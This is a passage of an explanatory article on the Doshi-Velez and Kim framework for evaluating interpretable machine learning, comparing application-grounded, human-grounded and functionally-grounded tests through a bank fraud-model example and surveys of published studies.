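# Application-grounded and human-grounded evaluation of machine-learning systems: the Doshi-Velez and Kim framework in practice

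## What are the three kinds of evaluation, and what problem were they meant to solve?

Application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally-grounded evaluation are three ways of testing whether people can understand and use a machine-learning system. In application-grounded evaluation, the system's intended users do their real task with it. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often without professional knowledge, do a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants, and a computer scores the system with a formula. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed the division in 2017 in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, better known by its later title, *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. The division is still a common starting point. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026),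 for example, traces the current ways of classifying such tests back to it.

### Models, explanations and study arms

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples how to turn an input into an output. Suppose a bank trains one on several years of card payments and a record of which ones were fraudulent. For each new payment, the model takes in features (the amount, the country, the device, the age of the account) and returns a score between 0 and 1. Payments that score above 0.5 go to a fraud analyst, who releases or blocks them. Such a model can contain thousands of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and an analyst who sees a score of 0.82 cannot tell how the model produced it.

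An explanation is information for that analyst about why the model gave its output. One common form, feature attribution, gives every feature a number to answer the question "which features mattered, and by how much?" (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). For the payment above, an attribution might start from an average score of 0.10, add 0.42 for the foreign country and 0.35 for the unfamiliar device, and subtract 0.05 because the customer has held the account for years, for a total of 0.82.

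LIME and SHAP are the best-known attribution methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the payment, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP uses a method from game theory to average how much the score changes when a feature joins each possible combination of the others. Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. The analyst could therefore get different reasons for the same flagged payment depending on which software the bank had installed.

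Stefanowski defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the feature values that would produce a different, typically more favourable, prediction. For instance, the model would have let the payment through if the customer had paid from a familiar device.

To find out whether either form helps the analyst, researchers run experiments that compare several conditions. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *OpenHEXAI*, built a toolkit for such experiments and tested it with three kinds of condition, in which participants saw the data alone, the data and the model's prediction, or the data, the prediction and an explanation. When participants judged credit applicants, their accuracy was 50% with the data alone, 62% with the prediction added, and 60% with both the prediction and a LIME explanation added. Without the prediction-only condition, researchers would have credited LIME with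 a ten-point gain that the prediction alone had already produced.

### What "interpretable" meant in 2017

In *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop talk on joint work with Kim, Doshi-Velez said the field's desire for interpretability was as vague as asking for "good predictions". Researchers who want good predictions have to specify whether they mean high average accuracy or, for example, high sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model catches. Doshi-Velez wanted the same precision for interpretability.

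When Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote their 2017 paper, a search returned more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years, but they found little agreement on what the word meant. Researchers supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, which use only a few features, and then presented an algorithm that found better models within that class. This let them treat sparsity as evidence that people could understand a model, without testing it with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches rely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

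They saw some value in these habits, since a researcher who finds a short list of rules clear is human, and humans are the right judges. But the habits don't settle whether all rule lists are equally easy to follow, how a model that relies on five features compares with one that relies on five typical past cases, or whether a doctor needs the same thing as a loan applicant. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up co-written by Doshi-Velez and Kim, gives a good example. Anyone would rather read a decision tree with 5 nodes than one with 5,000, but nobody knew whether it was more urgent to cut the number of nodes or to shorten the average path through them.

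Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can explain or present its workings "in understandable terms to a human". Under this definition, interpretability depends on both the system and the person trying to understand it, so a property of the system alone, such as the number of features it uses, can at best estimate it.

### Incompleteness, and why anyone needs an explanation

Many systems operate without explanations, including Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They need none either because mistakes have no significant consequences or because people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, so that the objective the system optimises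 or the tests it must pass leave out something people care about.

Doshi-Velez and Kim separate incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and reason with that figure. The bank's estimate of the fraud rate in a small country is also uncertain, and more data will reduce the uncertainty. The bank's problem is incomplete if it trains its model to minimise fraud losses but nobody specifies that customers who send money to relatives abroad should not be blocked every month. The model can meet its target and still block them. An error bar can't capture that harm, because the harm was never included in the problem. An analyst who sees "foreign country: +0.42" on many of these payments might notice it.

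The paper gives five situations of this sort. In science, nobody can state completely what would count as knowledge. In safety, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. In fairness, the notion may be too abstract to encode, or nobody may have anticipated a particular bias. An objective may be a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. The trade-off between two goals, such as privacy and prediction quality, may be unclear even when each goal is clear.

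Researchers who had formalised a goal, as some had for fairness and privacy, could pursue it directly without interpretability. Explanations are for goals that are hard to formalise. This creates a difficulty for functionally-grounded evaluation, which uses a formula to measure the quality of an explanation. The formula is a formal statement of what people find understandable, so it can be incomplete in the same way as the bank's objective.

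### The three kinds as the paper defines them

The standard example of application-grounded evaluation is a system for doctors who diagnose a particular disease. The best way to show that it works is to have doctors make diagnoses with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim borrow other examples from neighbouring fields. Researchers would test a visualisation for correcting outlines in microscopy images by having people correct outlines with it, and a homework-hint system by students' scores on a later test. They measure the outcome of the task, such as more errors found, new facts, or less discrimination. The experts may do the exact task or a shorter, partial version that more of them will agree to take on. Doshi-Velez and Kim count both as application-grounded, so the border with human-grounded evaluation is open to dispute. They recommend explanations written by people as an important baseline, since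 a system's explanation should compare well with a colleague's. Application-grounded evaluation takes a good deal of experts' time and careful experimental design, but it tests the system on its intended use, so researchers don't have to argue that results from a substitute task apply to the real one.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task, one meant to "maintain the essence of the target application". Lay participants are easier to find than experts and cost less. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this kind of evaluation when the target community is hard to reach, and above all for general questions about explanations. For example, to learn which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure, a researcher can design an abstract task and hold its overall difficulty constant, which is not possible on a hospital ward.

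Without a real end-task, the experimenter needs another measure, ideally one that depends only on the explanation and not on whether the model's prediction was correct. The paper proposes three tests. In binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output.

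Forced choice records people's preferences, so it still relies on "you'll know it when you see it" and only adds a count. Stefanowski describes a looser version, a survey in which 148 respondents looked at up to six explanations of why an image classifier had recognised an animal and picked at most two favourites. The method ProtoPNet won with 1,045 points, against 763 for ACE and 643 for RISE. The points record which explanations people liked, but someone may like an explanation without being able to say what the classifier would do with the next photograph. The two simulation tests, by contrast, have right answers. An early test similar to forward simulation was developed for topic models, which are programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. Participants have to find where someone has corrupted the model's true output, which they can do only if they have grasped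 the theme.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy, in place of people. This avoids the money, time and ethics approval that even a modest study with lay participants requires. But Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for classes of models, or for regularisers (penalties that push a model towards simplicity during training), that researchers have already validated with people, for instance in human-grounded experiments. They add that it may suit a method that is still immature, or a setting in which experiments on people would be unethical. Their two examples of appropriate use are improving the accuracy of a model type already proven to be interpretable and showing that a new method gives sparser models than its competitors. In both cases, they state in brackets their assumption that someone has run the human experiments.

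Researchers can easily drop that assumption, but without it they have no basis for choosing among scores. For counterfactual explanations alone, they measure how close the changed case is to the original, how few features change and how realistic the result is, among other things. Stefanowski observes that many of these measures conflict and that no method is best on all of them. The bank would need a study with people to find out which of these qualities its analysts need.

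### The payment model under each kind of evaluation

For an application-grounded test, the bank randomly assigns its own analysts to see either the score alone or the score with an attribution while they work the live queue for a month. It records the frauds they miss, the honest payments they block, the minutes they spend per case and the money lost. A third group could get a short note from an experienced colleague instead of the attribution. If the analysts with attributions lose less money in the same hours, the attributions work, at least for these analysts and this model. The test is slow because customers may take weeks to report a fraud, and every mistake affects a real customer.

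A human-grounded version might recruit 300 people online and show them invented payments, each with five features described in plain words. Participants would predict whether the model will flag a payment, name a change that would let it through, or choose between a LIME and a SHAP display. The bank could learn that people follow an attribution that lists three features much better than one that lists ten, but not whether its analysts will catch more fraud. A participant may predict perfectly that the model flags every large foreign payment without knowing which of those payments are fraudulent.

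The functionally-grounded version is a script that takes 10,000 flagged payments, replaces the features that the attribution ranks highest with typical values, and records how far the score falls. If the score barely moves, the attribution ranked the wrong features highest. This tests faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model, and it can run overnight. A good result is evidence about the attribution and the model. It would also be indirect evidence about analysts if earlier experiments had shown that they decide better with more faithful attributions.

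### Matching the evaluation to the claim

All three tests of the payment model are legitimate, but running the script doesn't justify claims about the analysts. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." Researchers who claim to help with a particular application should test in that application, or at least in a human experiment on a closely related task. Those who claim to have better optimised a class of models for a stated definition of interpretability should report functionally-grounded scores. A vendor who tells the bank that its software helps analysts catch fraud should therefore run a study with analysts, but a vendor who promises only shorter attributions at the same accuracy doesn't need to. The rule still allows plenty of inexpensive research, as long as researchers limit their claims to what they tested.

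Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask researchers to report how the problem formulation is incomplete, at what level they evaluated, which features of the task matter, and which features of the method they explored. They wanted a shared vocabulary so that readers could tell which results bear on their own problem. Five years later, Subhash, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that papers still used the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed 37 user studies and criticised inadequate task descriptions, experiments without context and too little testing with target users. Their review was prompted by contradictory findings, such as some studies finding that people over-trust a model's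 recommendations and others finding little sign of it. When papers describe the task poorly, readers cannot tell whether such results conflict or the studies examined different things.

Doshi-Velez and Kim returned to the framework in a 2018 book chapter, *Considerations for Evaluation and Generalization in Interpretable Machine Learning*. The chapter again defines interpretability, discusses when a system needs to be interpretable, and describes the kinds of evaluation. It ends with open problems for new researchers.

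### The matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted results from the cheaper kinds of evaluation to serve as a guide to results from the most expensive kind. They named three questions that researchers would have to answer: which formal proxies suit which real applications, which essential features of a real task a simplified one must preserve, and which factors to consider when characterising a proxy for explanation quality.

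To find these links from data, they proposed a matrix. Each row is a real task, each column a method, and each cell records how well people did on the task with the help of the method. One cell might hold the performance of doctors who used a decision tree less than four levels deep to identify pneumonia among American patients under 30. Given enough cells, a standard technique, matrix factorisation, describes each task *i* by a short list of numbers *u<sub>i</sub>* and each method *j* by a list *v<sub>j</sub>* of the same length, chosen so that multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products comes close to the observed cell:

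M<sub>ij</sub> ≈ u<sub>i1</sub>v<sub>j1</sub> + u<sub>i2</sub>v<sub>j2</sub> + … + u<sub>ik</sub>v<sub>jk</sub>

Researchers would then try to interpret the entries. If the first entry was high for tasks done in a hurry and for methods with brief output, time pressure would be a plausible factor. The bank could test two or three methods on its fraud queue, use the results to estimate the queue's list of numbers, and then predict how well the untested methods would work, much as a film service predicts ratings from the tastes of similar viewers.

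Doshi-Velez and Kim offered guesses about the factors as a starting point. Tasks might differ in whether the user needs to understand one decision or the model's general pattern, in where and how badly the problem formulation is incomplete, in how much time the user has, and in the user's expertise. A fraud analyst who has ninety seconds for each payment has a very different task from a compliance officer who has a week to look for bias. Methods might differ in their "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. A chunk can be a raw feature, a concept such as "neurological disorder" that covers many diseases, or a typical past case. Methods might also differ in the number of chunks, how they are arranged and combined, and how uncertainty is treated. Researchers could isolate each factor in inexpensive human-grounded experiments.

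Lage and colleagues did so for a few of them. They recruited 900 people online, of whom 367 passed the practice questions and other checks, and gave them sets of rules about the meals or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, verified a recommendation, or said whether a change in the input would alter the answer. New concepts slowed people down most, by up to about 20 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for longer explanations and a few seconds at most for repeated terms. Giving a new concept its own name and definition slowed people down, although the researchers had expected it to save time. None of the variations had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. The pattern held for both meals and medicines, which gives some hope of finding general principles.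 But the alien setting removes prior knowledge, which the 2017 paper expected to matter in experts. A fraud analyst already knows "card testing", a run of tiny payments by which thieves check that a stolen card works, as a single concept, and may not be slowed down when it appears in an explanation.

The matrix does not appear to exist. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, described it as a proposed project and suggested asking users directly what kind of explanation they need. Researchers have since built small tables with simplified tasks. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six attribution methods for images in three scenarios with 1,150 online participants. People studied examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its output on new images without seeing an explanation.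 A score of 1.34 means people who had studied the explanations were right about a third more often than those who had not.

| Method | Husky or wolf (biased classifier) | Leaves (hard for non-experts) | ImageNet photographs (half misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
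| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

GradCAM is the best method for exposing the biased classifier and the worst for the misclassified photographs, where no method helped. A single ranking of methods would hide this kind of interaction, which Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a matrix to capture. However, this table's 18 cells are far too few for factorisation, because a two-factor description has 14 free parameters, which leaves almost nothing to check it against.

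The toolkit of Ma and colleagues comes closest to the repository that the 2017 paper called for. Its seven datasets and six explanation methods give 42 cells, one for each pairing, and Ma and colleagues filled eight of them, using 371 participants. On the credit data, accuracy across four methods ranged from 55% with SmoothGrad to 76% with SHAP. On a criminal-justice dataset, accuracy with the same four methods was between 53% and 58%. These results cannot be combined with the ones above because they measure how often participants made correct decisions about people, not how often they correctly predicted a classifier's output. Participants also typically spent only four to eight seconds on each decision, so the credit task was not a realistic version of a loan officer's work.

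The gap exists partly because every cell in Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix is an application-grounded study, and these are expensive, as the two foresaw. It also exists partly because of what the field rewards. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on the foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that researchers have developed methods before settling what the methods are for and how to judge them, and that the field still lacks "a clear empirical signal of progress".

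## Where does the line between the kinds fall, and how often is each used?

Functionally-grounded evaluation is easy to recognise because it has no human participants. Researchers draw the line between application-grounded and human-grounded evaluation in different places, because each label covers several choices that can be made separately: the participants, the task, the measures and the setting.

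### Four choices behind each label

Some authors distinguish application-grounded from human-grounded evaluation by who takes part. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) states that human-grounded evaluation "does not involve domain experts but lay humans". Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, likewise reserve application-grounded evaluation for human experts and describe human-grounded evaluation as a test on "an arbitrary human in a general setting".

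Others look only at the task. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) separates realistic tasks from simplified ones and doesn't mention expertise. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) counts experiments in which people make decisions with a model's help as application-grounded, whoever the people are, and forward simulation as human-grounded. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) also considers the setting, and says an application-grounded test takes place in the environment where people will use the method.

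The 2017 text supports a loose reading. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that lay people "can" complete human-grounded studies, which doesn't exclude experts. Their application-grounded examples include students given homework hints as well as experts doing a shortened task. In each example, the intended users do all or part of the intended task.

An expert also may not be one of the intended users. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a reporting template for human-AI systems, cites a study in which teachers evaluated a tutoring system built for students. Teachers can judge whether a hint is correct and well pitched, but finding out whether students learn from it requires testing it with students.

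Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about an on-screen mock-up of an AI system with no working buttons. The participants were experts in their own fields, but the decision they faced was imagined, and the researchers recorded what they said they would do. None of the three labels fits this study well. The table lists it with other mixed cases and some clear ones.

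| Study | Who takes part | Task | What is measured | Setting | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud analysts on the live queue | Experts, intended users | Their job | Money lost, frauds missed | Workplace | Application-grounded |
| Fraud analysts on 40 old payments | Experts, intended users | Part of their job | Correct decisions | Meeting room | Application-grounded, unless the setting must be real |
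| Students with homework hints | Intended users, not experts | Their homework | Later test score | School | Application-grounded, unless experts are required |
| Online participants judging credit applicants | Lay people | Imitation of a loan officer's decision | Correct decisions | Online | Disputed |
| Doctors and teachers with a mock-up | Experts | Imagined decision | Stated actions | Online interview | Disputed |
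| People predicting an image classifier's output | Lay people | Forward simulation | Correct predictions | Online | Human-grounded |
| People choosing their favourite image explanation | Students and research staff | Picking favourites | Preference | Online | Human-grounded |

### What goes wrong when a paper reports only the label

The last two rows of the table have the same label, so a reader who knows only that a method "won a human-grounded evaluation" could easily mistake popularity for understanding.

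The label also doesn't show how participants differ. ProtoPNet won overall in the survey Stefanowski describes. Respondents who had used explanation methods before favoured it more strongly, while those who hadn't preferred its rival, ACE. Another team could repeat the survey with fewer computer-science students, get a different winner, and still give its study the same label.

Mistakes about application-grounded studies matter more, because readers give these studies more weight. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* cites, as an application-grounded example, a study of explanations for COVID-19 lung scans, which suggested that explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system. The participants were experts and the scans were real, but Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to measure the outcome of the task, such as errors found. Speith and Langer point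 out that an explanation can increase trust merely by making an output seem justified, and that such trust may be unwarranted. A hospital that reads "application-grounded evaluation with clinicians" may assume that diagnoses improved, when the researchers measured trust.

Some authors merge application-grounded and human-grounded evaluation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, describes the 2017 scheme as having two classes, human-grounded and "functionality-grounded", and calls human-grounded evaluation the gold standard. Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, claimed "strong evidence of success" only for application-grounded tests. Merging the two kinds gives an online survey of students the same standing as a trial with doctors.

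"Functionally-grounded" has changed meaning as well. Madsen and colleagues use it to mean faithful to the model, and "human-grounded" to mean useful to people, so they can describe an explanation itself as more or less human-grounded. Under the original definition, the number of features in an explanation is a functionally-grounded measure, though it is unrelated to faithfulness. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a decision-theory paper, applies "functionally-grounded" to explanations that researchers design and evaluate for a specific use, such as clinical decision support. This is close to the opposite of the 2017 meaning, in which a formula replaces the end use.

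Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by reporting the separate choices. Ma, Zhao and colleagues provide a template for recording what is being evaluated, how, by whom, over what period, and how the researchers checked that the evaluation itself was sound. They fill it in for AngleKindling, a system that suggests story angles to journalists. Twelve professional journalists, who were both experts and intended users, were paid $30 each to compare it with another tool in sessions of up to an hour. The researchers varied the order of the tools to limit learning effects, and measured the number of angles worth pursuing, mental demand and perceived helpfulness. A reader can tell from these details, but not from the label "application-grounded" alone, that the journalists were the right people but that nobody tested the system over weeks in a newsroom.

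### Proposed refinements

Speith and Langer keep the three kinds and add a second classification, based on the step that a measure examines. An explanation should give accurate and usable information, which should help a person understand the system, and that understanding should serve a further goal, such as fairer or more accurate decisions. For the bank's fraud queue, a researcher could check whether an attribution matches the model, whether analysts can name the factors that drive the score, and whether fraud losses fall. If losses stay the same, the check on understanding helps find the cause. Analysts who cannot name the factors need a clearer explanation, but those who can may have no use for the information.

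Speith and Langer sorted published measures by step and by whether they involve people, and found no automatic measure of the final goals. Moshkovitz and colleagues have since proposed a way to get one, which they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would choose an automatic score and test whether it predicts how well people do a specific task with the explanations. They would use the score in place of people only if it does, and only for that task. This would make the usefulness of sparsity and stability, which researchers often treat as good in themselves, a hypothesis that a study can refute.

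To apply this, the bank could have its analysts work with six attribution methods, record their losses under each, and run its overnight faithfulness script on the same six. If the script ranked the methods in roughly the same order as the losses, the bank could use it to screen a seventh. However, six methods are few for estimating a correlation, and the bank would need a new study before it used the script for its loan officers. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already asked researchers to validate proxies with people, but they accepted general human-grounded experiments as validation. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for evidence from the task itself, which is more convincing but more expensive. Their proposal saves money mainly where many developers work on the same task for years, and they describe it as a complement to studies with people.

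*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) uses the label "purpose-grounded" for evaluation that starts from what an explanation is for. It lists five purposes: improving the model, teaching people something, helping them judge when to rely on the model, recommending actions they will take, and keeping them engaged. Each purpose has its own outcome measure, such as the model's accuracy after an engineer has used the explanation to repair it. The label therefore restricts what researchers measure, but the participants can be experts, lay people or even language models that stand in for people.

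Mansi and colleagues would judge an explanation by the actions users take in response. They built a catalogue of such actions from 14 interviews with doctors and teachers, averaging 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined choosing drug dosages at a large hospital with help from an AI recommendation, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer-science courses. The researchers identified 12 categories of information and 60 actions from 737 quotations. They sorted the actions into interactions with the system, such as opening a patient's record; actions outside it, such as calling a pharmacist; and changes of mind, such as recognising another option.

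A developer would use the catalogue to write down which action each piece of information should lead to, then check whether users take that action. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a system that scores risks to children for use by welfare workers. Its developers may expect workers to change their decision about which case to investigate, but find that the workers mostly want to consult a colleague. The developers could then add the information workers need for that conversation. They would have learned from a test of accuracy alone that the score didn't help, but not what to change.

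The interviews also suggest that developers may be explaining the wrong things. Participants most often asked for cross-references to outside sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines and state teaching standards. Much of this information is about medicine or teaching rather than the model, so a more faithful attribution would not supply it.

However, the catalogue doesn't separate good actions from mistaken ones. Most of the instances counted were changes of mind (2,190), compared with 200 interactions with the system and 270 actions outside it. The changes of mind include greater trust, as when one doctor said, "I think I would trust the application more." An explanation that persuaded doctors to trust a faulty dosage would therefore have produced one of the listed actions. Researchers who adopt this approach still need to measure outcomes and observe what people do at work,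 because the interviews recorded only what people expected to do.

### How often researchers test with people

Two recent counts cover large numbers of papers. Both separate studies with people from studies without them, but neither separates application-grounded from human-grounded studies.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of published papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers that mentioned explainable AI or a close variant. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase that suggested human involvement, such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found a human study of some kind in 128 of the other 237. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the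 18,254.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues did not examine the other 18,001 papers. Their list of phrases leaves out "participants" and "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. A paper whose abstract mentioned a user study with 40 radiologists would count as having no human evaluation unless one of the listed phrases also appeared. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the search may be imprecise but reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. That supports their broader point that few papers test explanations with people, but it doesn't support the "fewer than 1%" in their title, because the search gives only a minimum.

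All 237 papers they read had a phrase about human involvement in the title or abstract, but 109 contained no human evaluation. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Others compared its output with labels that people had written earlier, or used data from people only to train the model. In this last group, the title or abstract may not have implied a human evaluation, since "human feedback" was one of the search phrases and also describes a way of training models.

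Many of the 128 human studies counted in the 0.7% were weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many recruited college students although the intended users were pilots, doctors or security experts, and some of those that did recruit experts had only two or three. In many papers the main question was whether participants thought the output was explainable, yes or no, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

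Moshkovitz and colleagues found a much higher share. They selected 617 papers that were mainly about explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. By its answers, 11% of the papers included a user study, 56% tested faithfulness, and 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. Papers that claimed to test faithfulness, usually with an automatic score, outnumbered those with user studies by about five to one.

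To check the model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen pairs of paper and question themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The question about user studies probably came up only once or twice among the 25. Because user studies are rare, a model that was wrong about 12% of papers on that question would make about as many errors as it reported user studies. The share of papers in which it reported them is stable, between 9% and 11% at each conference, but it would also be stable if the model made the same mistake everywhere.

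The difference between 0.7% and 11% has several causes:

- **Search method.** Suh and colleagues counted a study only if one of their phrases appeared in the title or abstract. Moshkovitz and colleagues put a direct question about user studies to a model for every paper.
- **Denominator.** A paper on crop disease that mentions explainable AI in its abstract and prints one SHAP chart belongs among the 18,254. Moshkovitz and colleagues would have excluded it, since explainability is not its main subject.
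- **Venue.** Scopus covers journals and conferences in every field, and Moshkovitz and colleagues covered three conferences in one field. When they applied their own method to small samples from a computer-vision conference (CVPR) and a language-processing conference (ACL) in 2025, the share with user studies rose to about 19% at both.

Neither figure is the rate for the whole field. Earlier counts that Suh and colleagues cite vary just as widely. None of 23 papers at a 2017 workshop included empirical testing with people, 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included user testing, and about a fifth of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated with users. The counts all show that most papers that propose or apply explanations don't test them with people.

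Application-grounded studies must be rarer still, since they are only some of the studies with people. Madsen and colleagues' survey reported that researchers rarely run them for language models. In 2024, *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* cited eight across all of natural language processing, under a definition that doesn't require experts, so a stricter definition could only shorten the list.

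### What researchers and practitioners say they do

Published papers may not reflect how people check explanations in their own projects, so Moshkovitz and colleagues also ran a survey. They analysed the 34 of 43 respondents who had used methods that explain a model after training, and left out the nine who had used only models that are interpretable by design. They asked how respondents had evaluated the correctness of the explanations in a recent project, and allowed more than one answer.

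| How respondents checked correctness | Share of 34 | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the domain | 38.2% | 13 |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 4 |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% | 5 |
| Did not check, and were unsure | 8.8% | 3 |

Half of the respondents had intended their explanations for domain experts outside machine learning, yet only four of the 34 ran a user study. The wording may account for part of this gap, since the question was about correctness and a user study is better suited to finding out whether an explanation is useful. The most common check also has a weakness, because a model may rely on something that no expert would expect. If the bank's model flags payments because of a quirk in how one branch records them,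 an analyst will think a faithful attribution is wrong and may accept a misleading one.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. The survey doesn't establish this, since it didn't ask people why they had avoided metrics. Lack of knowledge is a simpler possible reason, since 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. There were only 34 respondents, so each accounts for about three percentage points. The sample is also self-selected, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Since 70.6% of respondents worked in academia and only 17.6% in industry, the answers are better evidence about researchers than about companies such as the bank.

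## What does a simplified study with people measure, and does it predict the real task?

Ziadeh and Knoche point out that researchers who test explanations with people mostly recruit non-experts. The participants spend ten or twenty minutes on a simplified task, and the researchers hope the explanation that works best there will also work best for people who do the real task. Whether the result carries over depends on what the participants do in the simplified task.

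### How researchers run a forward-simulation study

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a typical procedure to find out how accurate a heatmap must be before it helps people. They recruited 200 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them £3 each. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of at least 98% on the site. They read instructions and then answered comprehension questions, and anyone who failed the questions twice could not continue.

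The rest saw 20 curves, one at a time. A heatmap on each curve marked the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used to sort it into class A or class B. Participants predicted the AI's choice and then learned what it was. From these training trials they could work out the rule that a peak in the marked part meant A and a valley meant B. They then did 20 similar test trials without being shown the answers. Each participant's score was the share of test trials they predicted correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The curves had no real-world meaning, so participants could not use prior knowledge. With about 50 people in each of four arms, the researchers expected an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The median completion time was just over 12 minutes.

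Online participants earn money by finishing, so some hurry and some cheat. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes networks of people who share advice on getting into paid surveys and trade worker accounts for Amazon Mechanical Turk, another recruitment site. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a newer problem, reporting a comparison of recruitment platforms that found little sign of chatbots on most of them, though chatbots appeared to have produced 16% of the data from Mechanical Turk.

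Researchers therefore add attention checks, such as asking what colour the sky is, and discard people who fail. A check this simple presumably wouldn't catch a chatbot, and checks can also remove the wrong people. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid a check inside an AI's explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw it failed. Yet participants had taken the task seriously. They were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% with the AI's help, and the researchers concluded that they had hidden the check too well. Excluding everyone who failed would have left only unusually careful readers and made explanations seem to get more attention than they do.

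### Calculating the score

The share of correct predictions doesn't measure what an explanation contributes, because people can predict some outputs without one. Researchers therefore subtract:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the bank asks lay participants to predict which of 40 payments its model will flag. One group averages 26 correct predictions (65%) without explanations and 30 (75%) with LIME, a gain of 10 percentage points. Another group averages 31 (77.5%) without explanations and 32 (80%) with SHAP, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. People learned more about the model from LIME, even though the SHAP group ended with higher accuracy.

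Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built their tests around this subtraction. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. For forward simulation, each student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for a set of new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal credit any improvement to the explanations. However, studying the examples a second time could also help, and separating the two effects would require a control group that studied them twice without explanations.

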